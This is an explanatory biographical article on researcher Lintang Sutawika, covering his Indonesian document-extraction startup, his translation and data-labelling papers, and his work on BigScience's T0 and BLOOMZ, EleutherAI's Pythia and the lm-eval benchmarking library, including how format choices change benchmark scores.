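# Lintang Sutawika: career and research from Konvergen AI to BigScience, EleutherAI and Carnegie Mellon

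## Who is Lintang Sutawika, and what did he do in Indonesia's AI industry?

Lintang Sutawika is an Indonesian researcher who works on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh, where he studies how to train models for long tasks such as fixing software. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the parts of a codebase that a bug report concerns. Before his PhD, he ran a startup in Jakarta that extracted data from identity cards and invoices for other businesses, and published research while working in industry. Several of his posts overlapped, and some of their dates are unconfirmed.

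| Period | Organisation | Role | Overlaps and open dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 to March 2022 | Konvergen AI, Jakarta | Cofounder and chief executive | Ends with the sale to Datasaur |
| 2021 to 2022 | BigScience, the open research workshop that built the multilingual model BLOOM | Contributor | Ran alongside his company work; the month he joined is open |
| From March 2022 | Datasaur, United States and Indonesia | Vice president of artificial intelligence | The month he left is open |
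| By 2023 | EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open language models, data and tools | Researcher | Overlaps with Datasaur; start and end are open |
| By January 2025 to the present | Carnegie Mellon University | PhD student | The month he began is open |

Most of these dates come from the affiliations listed on research papers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists him at both EleutherAI and Datasaur. By November 2023, when he helped teach a conference tutorial in Bali, *Current Status of NLP in South East Asia* (Aji, Forde and colleagues, 2023) listed only EleutherAI. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, includes BigScience papers from 2022 and 2023, so some of that work was published after the workshop had ended.

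A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and translate. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a large amount of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on examples of the behaviour its developers want, such as questions paired with good answers. A model works zero-shot when it does a task from an instruction alone, with no worked examples in the prompt. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A low-resource language has little text available for training, though it may have many speakers, as Javanese does. This matters more in Indonesia than in most countries, since Aji and colleagues count 711 languages there.

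### Konvergen AI

Sutawika met his cofounders, Roan Gylberth and Timotius Devin, in the master's programme in computer science at Universitas Indonesia. (An earlier conference paper, *Restricted Boltzmann machines for unsupervised feature selection* (Wasito and Sutawika, 2017), used a neural network to pick out informative genes from large datasets. Its second author, "Lintang A. Sutawika", is probably the same person.) The three students ran several image-processing projects together. Sutawika told the Indonesian technology site Hybrid that they saw that typing in data is simple once but overwhelming when someone has to do it repeatedly on a large scale (*Konvergen AI Introduces Data Capture Platform to Facilitate Photo Transcription*, 2020).

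They founded Konvergen AI in late 2018, with seed money from the venture capital firm GDP Venture. By April 2020 the company had processed more than one million documents. Sutawika was chief executive, and according to *Lintang Sutawika*, his author page at The Jakarta Post, he also oversaw the machine learning models behind the products.

One customer was a private bank that used the system to register new clients. A new client sends in a photograph of an eKTP, Indonesia's electronic identity card, and the bank needs the name, identity number and address in separate fields of its database. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the picture into typed characters, but it doesn't distinguish the printed word "name" from the client's actual name. Another step has to identify the name, number and address in the text and put each in the right field. Invoices are harder because every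 supplier lays them out differently and the total may be anywhere on the page.

When Hybrid objected that large cloud companies already sold OCR, Sutawika replied that their output still needed processing before a customer could use it. Konvergen AI sold a subscription that covered the whole process, from photograph to usable data. He added that his team had adjusted the system for "non-ideal conditions", which he did not specify but which probably included glare, blur and a tilted camera. The company aimed first at banks, insurers and lenders, and planned to add more document types and languages during 2020. It is hard to judge how well the product worked, because Hybrid's profile is based on an interview with Sutawika and gives no error rates.

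### The sale to Datasaur

Datasaur makes software for labelling data. Customers use it to mark up text, for instance by tagging every company name in a contract, and then train a model on the labelled examples. Ivan Lee, an Indonesian entrepreneur, founded the company in the United States, and most of its engineers worked in Indonesia. GDP Venture had invested in both Datasaur and Konvergen AI.

Datasaur's acquisition of Konvergen AI was announced in March 2022, according to DailySocial's *Datasaur Raises Initial Funding of 60 Billion Rupiah*. Lee gave a practical reason for it in *Datasaur acquires Konvergen AI*, writing that users were already uploading documents, running OCR on them and labelling the resulting text. The two companies had also worked together for years, and Datasaur had already integrated Konvergen AI's technology for reading handwriting and extracting fields from government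 identity documents.

Sutawika joined Datasaur as vice president of artificial intelligence after it bought a company he had cofounded. DailySocial's *AI Convergent Acquisition Datasaur, Wants to Become a Leader of "Data Labeling" Platform* (the site's English translation garbles the startup's name) quotes him describing the job as using research on zero-shot learning and weak supervision "to improve the labeling process". Weak supervision means labelling data with rough automatic rules, and he later published a paper on it.

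Accounts differ on who founded Konvergen AI. Hybrid named three founders in 2020 and printed a photograph of them. Lee's announcement and DailySocial's report of the sale name two, Sutawika and Devin, and neither mentions Gylberth.

### Research from industry

While still at Konvergen AI, Sutawika entered the 2021 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) with Jan Christian Blaise Cruz of Samsung Research Philippines. In WMT's annual shared tasks, teams build translation systems from the same data and the organisers score them on the same hidden test. The pair chose a track covering translation in all 30 directions between Javanese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil and English. They contributed equally and decided the order of their names by flipping a coin.

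In *Data Processing Matters*, Sutawika and Cruz (2021) kept the model standard and focused on the data. They trained a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, from scratch on the contest's sentence pairs. Much of this data came from software that had matched up web pages, often wrongly, so they wrote filters to remove duplicates, lines in the wrong language, stray keywords and very long lines.

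The number filter deletes pairs of sentences whose digits differ. Numbers usually survive translation unchanged, so such sentences are probably not translations of each other. For example, one Indonesian line in the data read "Di. 13:00 - 17:30", and its supposed Tagalog counterpart read "Mo. 13:00 - 18:00". The filter deletes this pair because 17:30 does not match 18:00. Another pair gave a price as "1,2835" in Indonesian and "1.2835" in Tagalog. The filter keeps this pair because it ignores punctuation and the digits are the same. The test is crude and will sometimes delete a good translation in which "2" is written as "two", but it takes little enough compute to run on tens of millions of lines. Together the filters removed half of the English–Indonesian data and 87% of the English–Javanese data, which fell from about 3 million lines to 389,000.

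The contest scored systems by BLEU, a measure of how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. In its usual form,

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's output that also occur in the human reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. (The pair reported a variant that counts pieces of words, which suits languages with long compound forms.) A perfect copy of the reference scores 100. A good translation in different words can score badly, which is the measure's best-known weakness.

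On the hidden test, their system averaged 22.97 BLEU and came sixth overall. It came first for Indonesian to Javanese, scoring 24.05 against 23.79 for the system that won the track. To measure how much cleaning the data had helped, they also trained an identical model on the raw data. Cleaning raised the score on the public test set by 1.91 points, from 21.01 to 22.92. The paper's text reports a gain in all 30 directions, but its results table shows that the model trained on raw data did better from English to Malay.

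Sutawika and Cruz's experiment showed that cleaning data is worthwhile on its own, especially for a small team with eight graphics processors and little time. They also concluded that data quality matters as much as model design, if not more, but their results don't support a claim that strong. The winning team started from a pretrained model and finished about 11 points ahead on average, several times the gain from cleaning. First place in Javanese was decided by a quarter of a point.

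The two entered again in 2022, this time for translation between English and 22 African languages. Cruz and Sutawika (2022), in *Samsung Research Philippines - Datasaur AI's Submission for the WMT22 Large Scale Multilingual Translation Task*, started from mT5-Small, a pretrained multilingual model with about 300 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They kept these fixed and trained adapters, small modules added to the model. For comparison, they trained a single adapter on all 44 translation directions at once. Their main system had 22 adapters, one for each language paired with English, and a further layer that learned how to mix their outputs. This design was meant to keep languages with little data from having to share an adapter's limited capacity with languages that had more.

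The mixed system scored higher on at least two of three automatic measures in 32 of the 44 directions. Most of the gains went to the languages with the least data. But the scores were very low throughout, and the translations would not have been usable. Average BLEU rose from 1.52 to 1.61, and English to Oromo, one of the improvements highlighted in the paper, went from 0 to 0.1. Scores often fell for languages with more data, and Afrikaans to English dropped from 8.3 to 6.1. Cruz and Sutawika acknowledged that many results were far from the state of the art, and said they chose the smallest mT5 model because of limited resources.

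Both entries date from an earlier period of machine translation. In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro appears alongside specialised translation systems. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the organisers combined scores from models trained to predict human ratings with scores from LLM judges, which are language models used to grade other models' output, and did not use BLEU.

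Sutawika's last paper from Datasaur addressed the labelling problem he had described when he joined. In *Utilizing Weak Supervision to Generate Indonesian Conservation Datasets*, Fransiska, Pitaloka and colleagues (2023) collected articles from the Indonesian edition of Mongabay, an environmental news site, and split them into 4,896 chunks. They wanted to tag each chunk with topics from a list of 31 and label its sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Labelling everything by hand is slow, so the team wrote short rules in code to assign labels and had people check only the validation and test sets, about a fifth of the chunks.

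A typical rule checks for keywords. The one for natural disasters assigns its tag if the text contains any of a few Indonesian words, such as those for flood, fire and earthquake. The tag for climate and weather has two rules. One applies if the text contains words such as *iklim* (climate). The other applies only if everyday words such as *hujan* (rain) appear more than three times, since many articles mention rain in passing. The sentiment rules then use the tags as input.

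No single rule is reliable, so each chunk's label comes from combining the rules' votes. Suppose a chunk describes a flood, a quarrel over land and a project to replant mangroves. Two sentiment rules vote "negative" because of the flood and the quarrel, and one votes "positive" because of the mangroves. A simple majority makes the chunk negative. The votes can also serve as a soft label, here two-thirds negative and one-third positive, which preserves the uncertainty when training the model. The team also tried a more elaborate method that uses how often the rules agree and disagree across the whole collection to estimate how much weight to give each one, so a dependable rule can outvote two poor ones.

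The weighted method was slightly better for sentiment, and the plain majority vote was slightly better for tags. Fine-tuning IndoBERT, a model pretrained on Indonesian text, gave the best results for both. It got the sentiment right for 59.79% of the test chunks, compared with 44.74% for a model pretrained on English. IndoBERT's accuracy was still weak for a task with only three possible answers, and it had particular trouble telling positive articles from neutral ones. A stricter set of sentiment rules, which contradicted one another less often but applied to fewer chunks, did worse, at 50.31%, so for this dataset, covering more chunks helped more than reducing contradictions.

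The paper also demonstrated Datasaur's labelling tool, which the team used throughout. Sutawika is the last of its five authors. He did the work at Datasaur, according to a footnote, but the paper already lists him at EleutherAI.

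## What did he help to build at BigScience and EleutherAI?

BigScience was a year-long project to build a large language model in public. Few organisations could afford to train large models then, and many of those that could kept them private. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started the project, and a French public grant provided computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), and hundreds of them contributed to the data, code or models the project released. Participants split into 30 working groups, and the organisers encouraged them to join more than one.

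Sutawika had joined BigScience by October 2021, when a paper from its prompt-writing group listed the project as his affiliation. He was still running Konvergen AI. He probably joined through the prompt-writing group, which had openly called for volunteers. The BLOOM paper credits him under prompt engineering, model architecture and evaluation, but does not list him among the "major contributors", a category for people who were indispensable or gave the project more than a fifth of their time.

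### T0 and training on instructions

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do some tasks zero-shot, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. It had 175 billion parameters, and this ability seemed to need a very large model. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tried to teach the ability directly to a much smaller model, T0.

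They rewrote existing datasets as prompts, meaning instructions or questions in ordinary language. Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each entry in a dataset for this task contains a premise, a hypothesis and a number that stands for the answer. A template turns the entry into a question such as "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and the number into "yes", "maybe" or "no". If the premise is "The cat is asleep on the sofa" and the hypothesis is "The cat is awake", the model should answer "no".

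Volunteers wrote several templates for each dataset, and the organisers encouraged variety. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The collection, called P3, grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets. Authorship of the paper required contributing prompts for at least three datasets, so Sutawika presumably wrote some.

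The team then fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. They excluded four kinds of task from training: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0's scores on these four therefore measure how well the training carried over to new kinds of task.

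T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because T0's scores are medians over many prompts and GPT-3's come from a single prompt per dataset. When Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 themselves on one yes-or-no dataset, OpenAI's prompt scored 58.8%, and nine other wordings had a median of 53%, close to guessing. This suggests that T0 depended less on exact wording than GPT-3 did, though they checked only one dataset.

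Google researchers developed nearly the same method at the same time for a model called FLAN. Their 8-billion-parameter model became worse at new tasks after this kind of training, whereas the BigScience team saw gains even at 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suspected that T5's different pretraining and their own more varied prompts explained the difference, but they did not test this. T0 was also far from a reliable assistant. A version trained on more datasets answered "yes" when asked whether the Earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism.

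According to the contribution statement, Sutawika "helped with evaluation and writing". The team sorted the author list by contributions to the code, and he is fifth, directly after the four joint leaders.

The method has stayed in use longer than the model and is now a routine part of post-training. Most researchers call it instruction tuning, the name Google's team used.

### Choosing a design for BLOOM

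BigScience intended its main model, BLOOM, to cover dozens of languages. The team had about a million hours on Nvidia's A100 graphics processors, enough for only one full-sized attempt, so they tested design choices on small models first. Most of the trials in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used models with 1.3 billion parameters. The team trained each on 112 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared their average zero-shot accuracy on 27 English tasks, where guessing would score 33.3%.

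The largest gain came from changing how the model keeps track of word order. Most models at the time learned a separate marker for each position in the text. A newer method, ALiBi, uses no markers and instead gives less weight to words the further back they are. The model with ALiBi scored 43.70%, against 41.71% with learned markers. Training data mattered too. A model trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's mixture of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, scored 42.79%, about a point more than one trained on OSCAR, a collection of filtered web pages.

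Training on 13 languages instead of English alone lowered the English score from 41.72% to 38.55%. Larger models did better with multilingual training. In further trials, the smallest models got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, while the largest kept improving in every language.

To choose the final size, the team used a standard approximation for the cost of training:

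C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their budget came to about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. The scaling laws they had fitted, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, favoured 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. They chose a smaller model and more text, so that low-resource languages would get enough training. With N at 176 billion, the formula gives about 368 billion tokens, and BLOOM eventually trained on 366 billion.

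That choice looked wrong within months, after DeepMind researchers published new scaling laws in 2022. For this budget, the laws implied a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that they did not have a trillion tokens of good multilingual text. BigScience's whole training collection, ROOTS, contained about 341 billion tokens.

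The study does not list each author's contributions, and Sutawika is 15th of 19 authors, in an alphabetical part of the list. The BLOOM paper places the study's authors in a category for people who ran experiments on the architecture and training objective.

BLOOM took three and a half months to train on 384 processors. ROOTS covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could add a language if they agreed to choose sources and guide the processing. Indonesian made up about 1.2% of the text, and Javanese was absent. On a set of English tests, BLOOM scored about the same as the original GPT-3 and below newer models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. It is now a historical model, and even in 2022 its zero-shot scores on several multilingual tests were close to chance.

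### BLOOMZ and mT0

The obvious remedy was to fine-tune BLOOM as the team had fine-tuned T5. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BLOOM and Google's multilingual mT5 on a broader version of P3 to produce BLOOMZ and mT0. This is Sutawika's best-documented work at BigScience. He is third of 19 authors, one of six people who started the project and one of five who wrote the training and evaluation code. He also contributed to the paper. Niklas Muennighoff created the dataset, ran all the evaluations and wrote most of the text.

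The new dataset, xP3, covered the same 46 languages as BLOOM and added tasks such as translation and writing code. English made up 39% of it. For some African languages, such as Twi, the only examples were translations. The prompts were in English even when the material was not, so an example might pair two Spanish sentences with an English question about whether they mean the same thing. For a second version, xP3mt, the team used Google's translation service to put many of the prompts into the language of the material, so the same question appeared in Spanish and the correct answer became "Sí".

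The table gives average accuracy for the largest models, BLOOMZ with 176 billion parameters and mT0 with 13 billion. "MT" marks the versions trained on xP3mt. XNLI tests natural language inference, and each question has three possible answers. Questions in the other tests have two possible answers and cover sentence completion (XCOPA and XStoryCloze) and pronouns (XWinograd).

| Test | Prompts used in the test | BLOOMZ | BLOOMZ-MT | mT0 | mT0-MT |
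|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | English | 52.99 | 49.01 | 48.24 | 51.29 |
| XNLI | Translated by people | 40.40 | 43.88 | 44.95 | 46.87 |
| XNLI | Translated by machine | 37.56 | 41.16 | 39.31 | 41.66 |
| XCOPA | English | 72.52 | 73.24 | 81.40 | 80.36 |
| XCOPA | Translated by machine | 70.04 | 71.84 | 81.16 | 79.64 |
| XStoryCloze | English | 81.73 | 81.39 | 81.99 | 82.30 |
| XStoryCloze | Translated by machine | 80.89 | 81.76 | 83.37 | 82.86 |
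| XWinograd | English | 60.07 | 59.15 | 70.49 | 73.24 |
| XWinograd | Translated by machine | 58.48 | 60.14 | 66.89 | 72.33 |

BLOOMZ did much better on XNLI when the instructions were in English, a drawback for a model meant to serve people who don't speak it. Training on machine-translated prompts raised its score by about 3.5 points with human-translated instructions but lowered it by about 4 with English ones. (The paper's text and table give slightly different XNLI averages but show the same pattern.) For mT0, training on the translated prompts improved results on XNLI and XWinograd with both English and human-translated instructions, and made little difference on other tasks.

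Fine-tuning BLOOM on the original P3, whose tasks are all in English, also improved its sentence completion in other languages by more than 50%. This matters for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, because collecting thousands of worked tasks is far easier in English.

Muennighoff and colleagues also reported gains in languages that nobody had deliberately included in BLOOM's training. They found traces of these languages in ROOTS, and estimated that BLOOM had seen about 20 million tokens of Thai by accident. They conjectured that the models were learning skills that don't depend on a particular language. They may be right, but a model can also beat chance on XNLI with little understanding of the language. The team looked for one such shortcut, differences in how similar the paired sentences were, and thought it too weak to explain the gains.

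mT0 did better overall than BLOOMZ despite having a thirteenth of the parameters. The team attributed this partly to mT5's architecture and partly to its longer pretraining, on a trillion tokens, which fits DeepMind's advice to train smaller models on more data.

Fine-tuning on xP3 made the models too brief for some tasks, because most of its examples have very short answers. On HumanEval, a test of writing small programs, BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than BLOOM and solved 12.06% of the problems on the first try, down from 15.52%. Forcing the model to write a minimum amount raised its score on one translation task by 9 BLEU points, so it still had at least some of the ability it seemed to have lost.

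Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM+1*, then added eight languages to BLOOM after its training finished. Their methods included continued pretraining, which carries on the original training with text in the new language, and training adapters, the small added modules that Sutawika and Cruz used in their 2022 translation entry. Adapters worked better for the larger models. Success depended mainly on how much text the team had in the new language, and hardly at all on features such as its writing system. For BLOOMZ, the best method was to include the new language in the mixture of fine-tuning tasks. Sutawika is eighth of 15 authors.

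### EleutherAI and Pythia

According to Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience began. It had already released the Pile and several models trained on it. The tasks for BLOOM's design trials came from its testing library, lm-eval. Sutawika had probably joined EleutherAI by the end of 2022, since *BLOOM+1* lists him at both EleutherAI and Datasaur. Several EleutherAI researchers were already his co-authors at BigScience, and he may have joined through them.

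In the BLOOM design study, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that BigScience trained for longer on the Pile scored 43.46%, while an OpenAI model of apparently the same size scored 45.30%. The team suspected that OpenAI had better data but could not check, because OpenAI had published neither the data nor the model's exact size. EleutherAI's next project addressed this problem.

Pythia is a set of models made for this sort of comparison. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and saved copies of each model during training. If the 12-billion-parameter model can recall a fact that the 1-billion-parameter model can't, a difference in training data cannot be the cause. Researchers can also compare the saved copies of one model to find the point at which it learned the fact, then look up the text it had just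 been trained on.

Training one full set of models at all eight sizes took 136,070 processor-hours, more than half of them for the largest model. The team trained a second set on a version of the Pile without duplicates and then had to retrain both, which brought the total to 544,280 hours, about half of what BLOOM used. Schoelkopf, one of the two lead authors, lists pretraining the suite among her main projects. Sutawika is 12th of 13 authors.

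Pythia's models are weak by current standards, but researchers ran experiments on them rather than using them as assistants. For example, *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of topological structure in language models, used Pythia for its work on Transformers.

One early use was a study of memorisation, on which Sutawika is third of seven authors. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word when given the beginning. This is a problem when the passage is private or under copyright, so developers would like to know about it before paying to train a large model. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they could predict it from a small model, or from a large one partway through training.

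The precision of such a warning is the share of flagged passages that the large model does memorise, and its recall is the share of all memorised passages that it flags. Suppose a large model will memorise 100 passages, and a small model flags 30, of which 27 are correct. Precision is 90%, but recall is only 27%. The other 73 passages go unnoticed, and any of them could contain someone's medical record, so low recall is the more serious fault for a developer who wants to keep private data from leaking.

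The team did find passages that large models memorised but smaller ones showed no sign of memorising. They called this "emergent memorization" and recommended further study with models above 12 billion parameters. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a later study, trained a separate model to predict memorisation from the context. Prediction was possible but worked better for text that the language model had not memorised, so the dangerous cases were harder to identify.

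### Pile-T5 and the Common Pile

Sutawika also worked on Pile-T5, EleutherAI's version of the T5 design that T0 had used. EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, which includes source code, instead of the filtered web pages used for the original T5. His Hugging Face account has copies of Pile-T5 in four sizes and one copy of the original T5, all fine-tuned for CodeXGLUE, a set of programming tasks. He probably made these to measure the effect of the new training data. He also took part in discussions on EleutherAI's model pages, where users asked about a missing padding token and a broken link.

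The Pile and ROOTS both include text from the open web, much of it under copyright, which limits how others can use such collections. BigScience could republish only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. Researchers who wanted the rest had to apply for access.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by collecting only public-domain and openly licensed text. They gathered eight terabytes, ten times the size of the original Pile. The team included researchers from EleutherAI, the University of Toronto, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. Sutawika is 13th of 27 authors, and the paper lists him at both EleutherAI and Carnegie Mellon.

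Sutawika has written that "equitable and accessible language technologies" depend on well-governed open-source artifacts, and that he tries to advocate for open-source initiatives such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute. His work at BigScience partly supports this view. Anyone could download BLOOM and adapt it to a new language, as the *BLOOM+1* team did. But BLOOMZ tended to do best in the languages with the most training text, and *BLOOM+1* found that success in adding a language depended mainly on how much text was available. An open licence lets people share existing Javanese text, but someone still has to collect or write more.

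## What did he do for the LM Evaluation Harness, and what does he say about testing language models?

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, is EleutherAI's open library for running benchmarks on language models. A researcher names a model and some benchmarks, and lm-eval sends the questions to the model and computes the scores. EleutherAI built it in 2021, before Sutawika joined, originally to compare results with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Leo Gao is listed first in the project's preferred citation and probably led the early work.

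Without a shared library, every research team has to write its own code for each benchmark, and the versions end up slightly different. According to EleutherAI's manual, *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), the lm-eval library covers more than 60 standard benchmarks, and dozens of organisations, including Nvidia and Cohere, use it internally. It also ran the tests for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and researchers used it to evaluate Pythia and BLOOMZ.

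Sutawika was one of the harness's maintainers, and much of his recorded work went into version 0.4, which EleutherAI released in December 2023. That version let people describe a benchmark in a short configuration file instead of a Python program. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes*, which also cover earlier versions, list his change "Configurable-Tasks" alongside several by Hailey Schoelkopf on the same redesign. He also added a task for P3, the prompt collection behind T0, and improved the documentation. For version 0.4.1 he simplified the code that runs an evaluation, withdrew the change, and submitted a second attempt. In version 0.4.2 he made benchmarks load faster and let benchmark groups contain other groups. The notes give only the titles of changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the final design was his.

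Sutawika's own web page describes this work in the past tense. Baber Abbasi now does much of the maintenance and prepared version 0.4.12, released on 11 May 2026 and the latest on the library's package page. It supports more ways of running models and adds tests such as InfiniteBench, which uses texts of more than 100,000 tokens. None of the listed changes is Sutawika's, but the archived copy of the release, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026), lists him first among its creators. The order may reflect contributions over the library's whole history.

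### How a test runs

Each benchmark has a task file with a version number, which the maintainers raise whenever a change would affect scores. The file specifies the dataset, the scoring rule, and a template for turning each entry into a prompt. For a science quiz, the template might be "Question: {question} Answer:". The library fills in the question and then makes one of three types of request to the model.

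A log-likelihood request measures how probable a given answer is according to the model. Suppose the question is which gas plants take in to make sugar, and the options include "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide". A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, so lm-eval can feed it the question together with an answer and look up the probability of each token in that answer. It then adds up the logarithms:

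log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this works even for a pretrained model that can't follow instructions.

Long answers are at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose the correct answer is "carbon dioxide", which is two tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.18. The model picks "oxygen" instead, because it is one token with a probability of 0.2. lm-eval can also divide each answer's total log-probability by its length in bytes. "Oxygen" then gets −1.61/6 = −0.27 and "carbon dioxide" gets −1.71/14 = −0.12, so the model is right. Researchers use both rules, and readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "accuracy".

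A perplexity request measures how well the model predicts a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

where N is the number of tokens and each probability depends on the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Because models divide text into tokens differently, lm-eval also reports the figure per word and per byte.

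In a generation request, the model writes freely until a stopping point, and lm-eval searches the text for the answer, such as the number after "The answer is". This is closest to how people use chatbots, but a correct answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong. In version 0.4.2, one contributor changed the prompts and search rules for some reasoning tasks, and the Orca 2 model's score rose from 0% to 42%. Generation is the only option for many commercial models, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat services don't provide the probabilities that lm-eval needs for the other two request types.

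Finally, the library averages the results and reports a standard error, an estimate of how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. Shared code can still contain mistakes. For example, until version 0.4.12, the template for RACE, a reading test, left out the body of the question.

### The Key Problem

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of work on lm-eval to explain why published scores are hard to compare. Sutawika is one of the paper's three lead authors, and the team revised it in May 2026.

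They start from what they call the Key Problem, which is that people can express the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same technology researchers are trying to test. Asked why the sky is blue, one model might mention Rayleigh scattering, while another might explain that air deflects blue light more than red. A program that looks for the words "Rayleigh scattering" would mark the second answer wrong.

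Researchers can avoid the problem by restricting the possible answers, as multiple-choice tests do, or by choosing tasks such as programming, where software can check the result. They can also score answers with a formula such as BLEU, which counts overlapping words, or with an LLM judge, but both make mistakes. Human experts are slow and expensive, and can misjudge facts. Biderman and colleagues concentrate on multiple choice, the approach they know best.

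The 2024 version presented lm-eval in the body of the paper, but the revision moves most of the library's design to an appendix and adds a discussion of incentives. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements, because AI companies need to attract customers and justify enormous investments. A company can choose tasks or prompts that make its model look good, and outsiders can't check its scores if it never releases the model. Even when it sells access, independent researchers have to pay for every test.

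They mainly recommend that researchers publish their evaluation code, exact prompts and model outputs, so that others can score the answers again. They also advise researchers to run rival models themselves instead of copying numbers from other papers, read some of the outputs before trusting a score, and report how uncertain the score is. In the revision, they also call for common reporting standards and tests that resemble real use.

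When researchers disagree about how to run a benchmark, the lm-eval team gives priority to any method that the people who train models widely agree on, and then to an official implementation. This is in tension with the paper's complaint about incentives, because it favours model developers, who have most to gain from flattering settings. The team argues that developers are hard to persuade and outsiders often can't rerun their models, so copying their methods may be the only way to get comparable numbers. The rule also requires widespread agreement, which makes it harder for a single company to exploit.

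### The ARC Challenge example

The paper's main example uses ARC Challenge, a set of science questions that nearly all have four options. In one format, the prompt contains only the question, and lm-eval compares how probable each answer is as a continuation. In the other, the prompt also lists the options as A, B, C and D, and lm-eval compares the probabilities of the letters. Switching formats requires changing two lines in the task file.

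The team also tested MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Both MMLU prompts listed the lettered options, but the team scored the text of each answer in one setting and its letter in the other. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ARC, answers as continuations | ARC, lettered options | MMLU, answer text | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
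| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

The format had a large effect on these models, which are now dated. Lettered options raised Mistral-7B's ARC score by 22.3 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14.3, to about the level of guessing. If one developer had reported Mixtral's score with continuations and another Mistral-7B's with letters, the smaller model would have seemed almost 16 points better.

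A low score can be misleading, as it was for EleutherAI's own model, GPT-NeoX-20B. On ARC's easier questions, it scored 72.4% with continuations and 26.5% with letters. The team read its outputs and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format. If that format had been standard in 2020, they write, researchers might have concluded that the Pile was bad training data and wasted many hours of work and processor time trying to fix the wrong problem.

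Biderman and colleagues report a margin of 2.86 points for Mistral-7B's 50.1%. This is a 95% confidence interval, and the usual formula reproduces it:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions, which is 1,172 for ARC Challenge. The standard error is √(0.501 × 0.499 / 1,172) = 0.0146, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0286, or 2.86 points. The interval runs from about 47.2% to 53.0%, well below the 72.4% that the same model scored with letters.

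The formula treats the questions as a random sample and estimates how much the score would change with a different sample. It doesn't measure the effect of the prompt's format, because the format stays the same throughout. Four times as many questions would halve the margin to 1.43 points, but the gap between the formats would probably still be about 22 points. On MMLU, which has many more questions and margins below one point, the format still moved Mistral-7B's score by 10.3 points.

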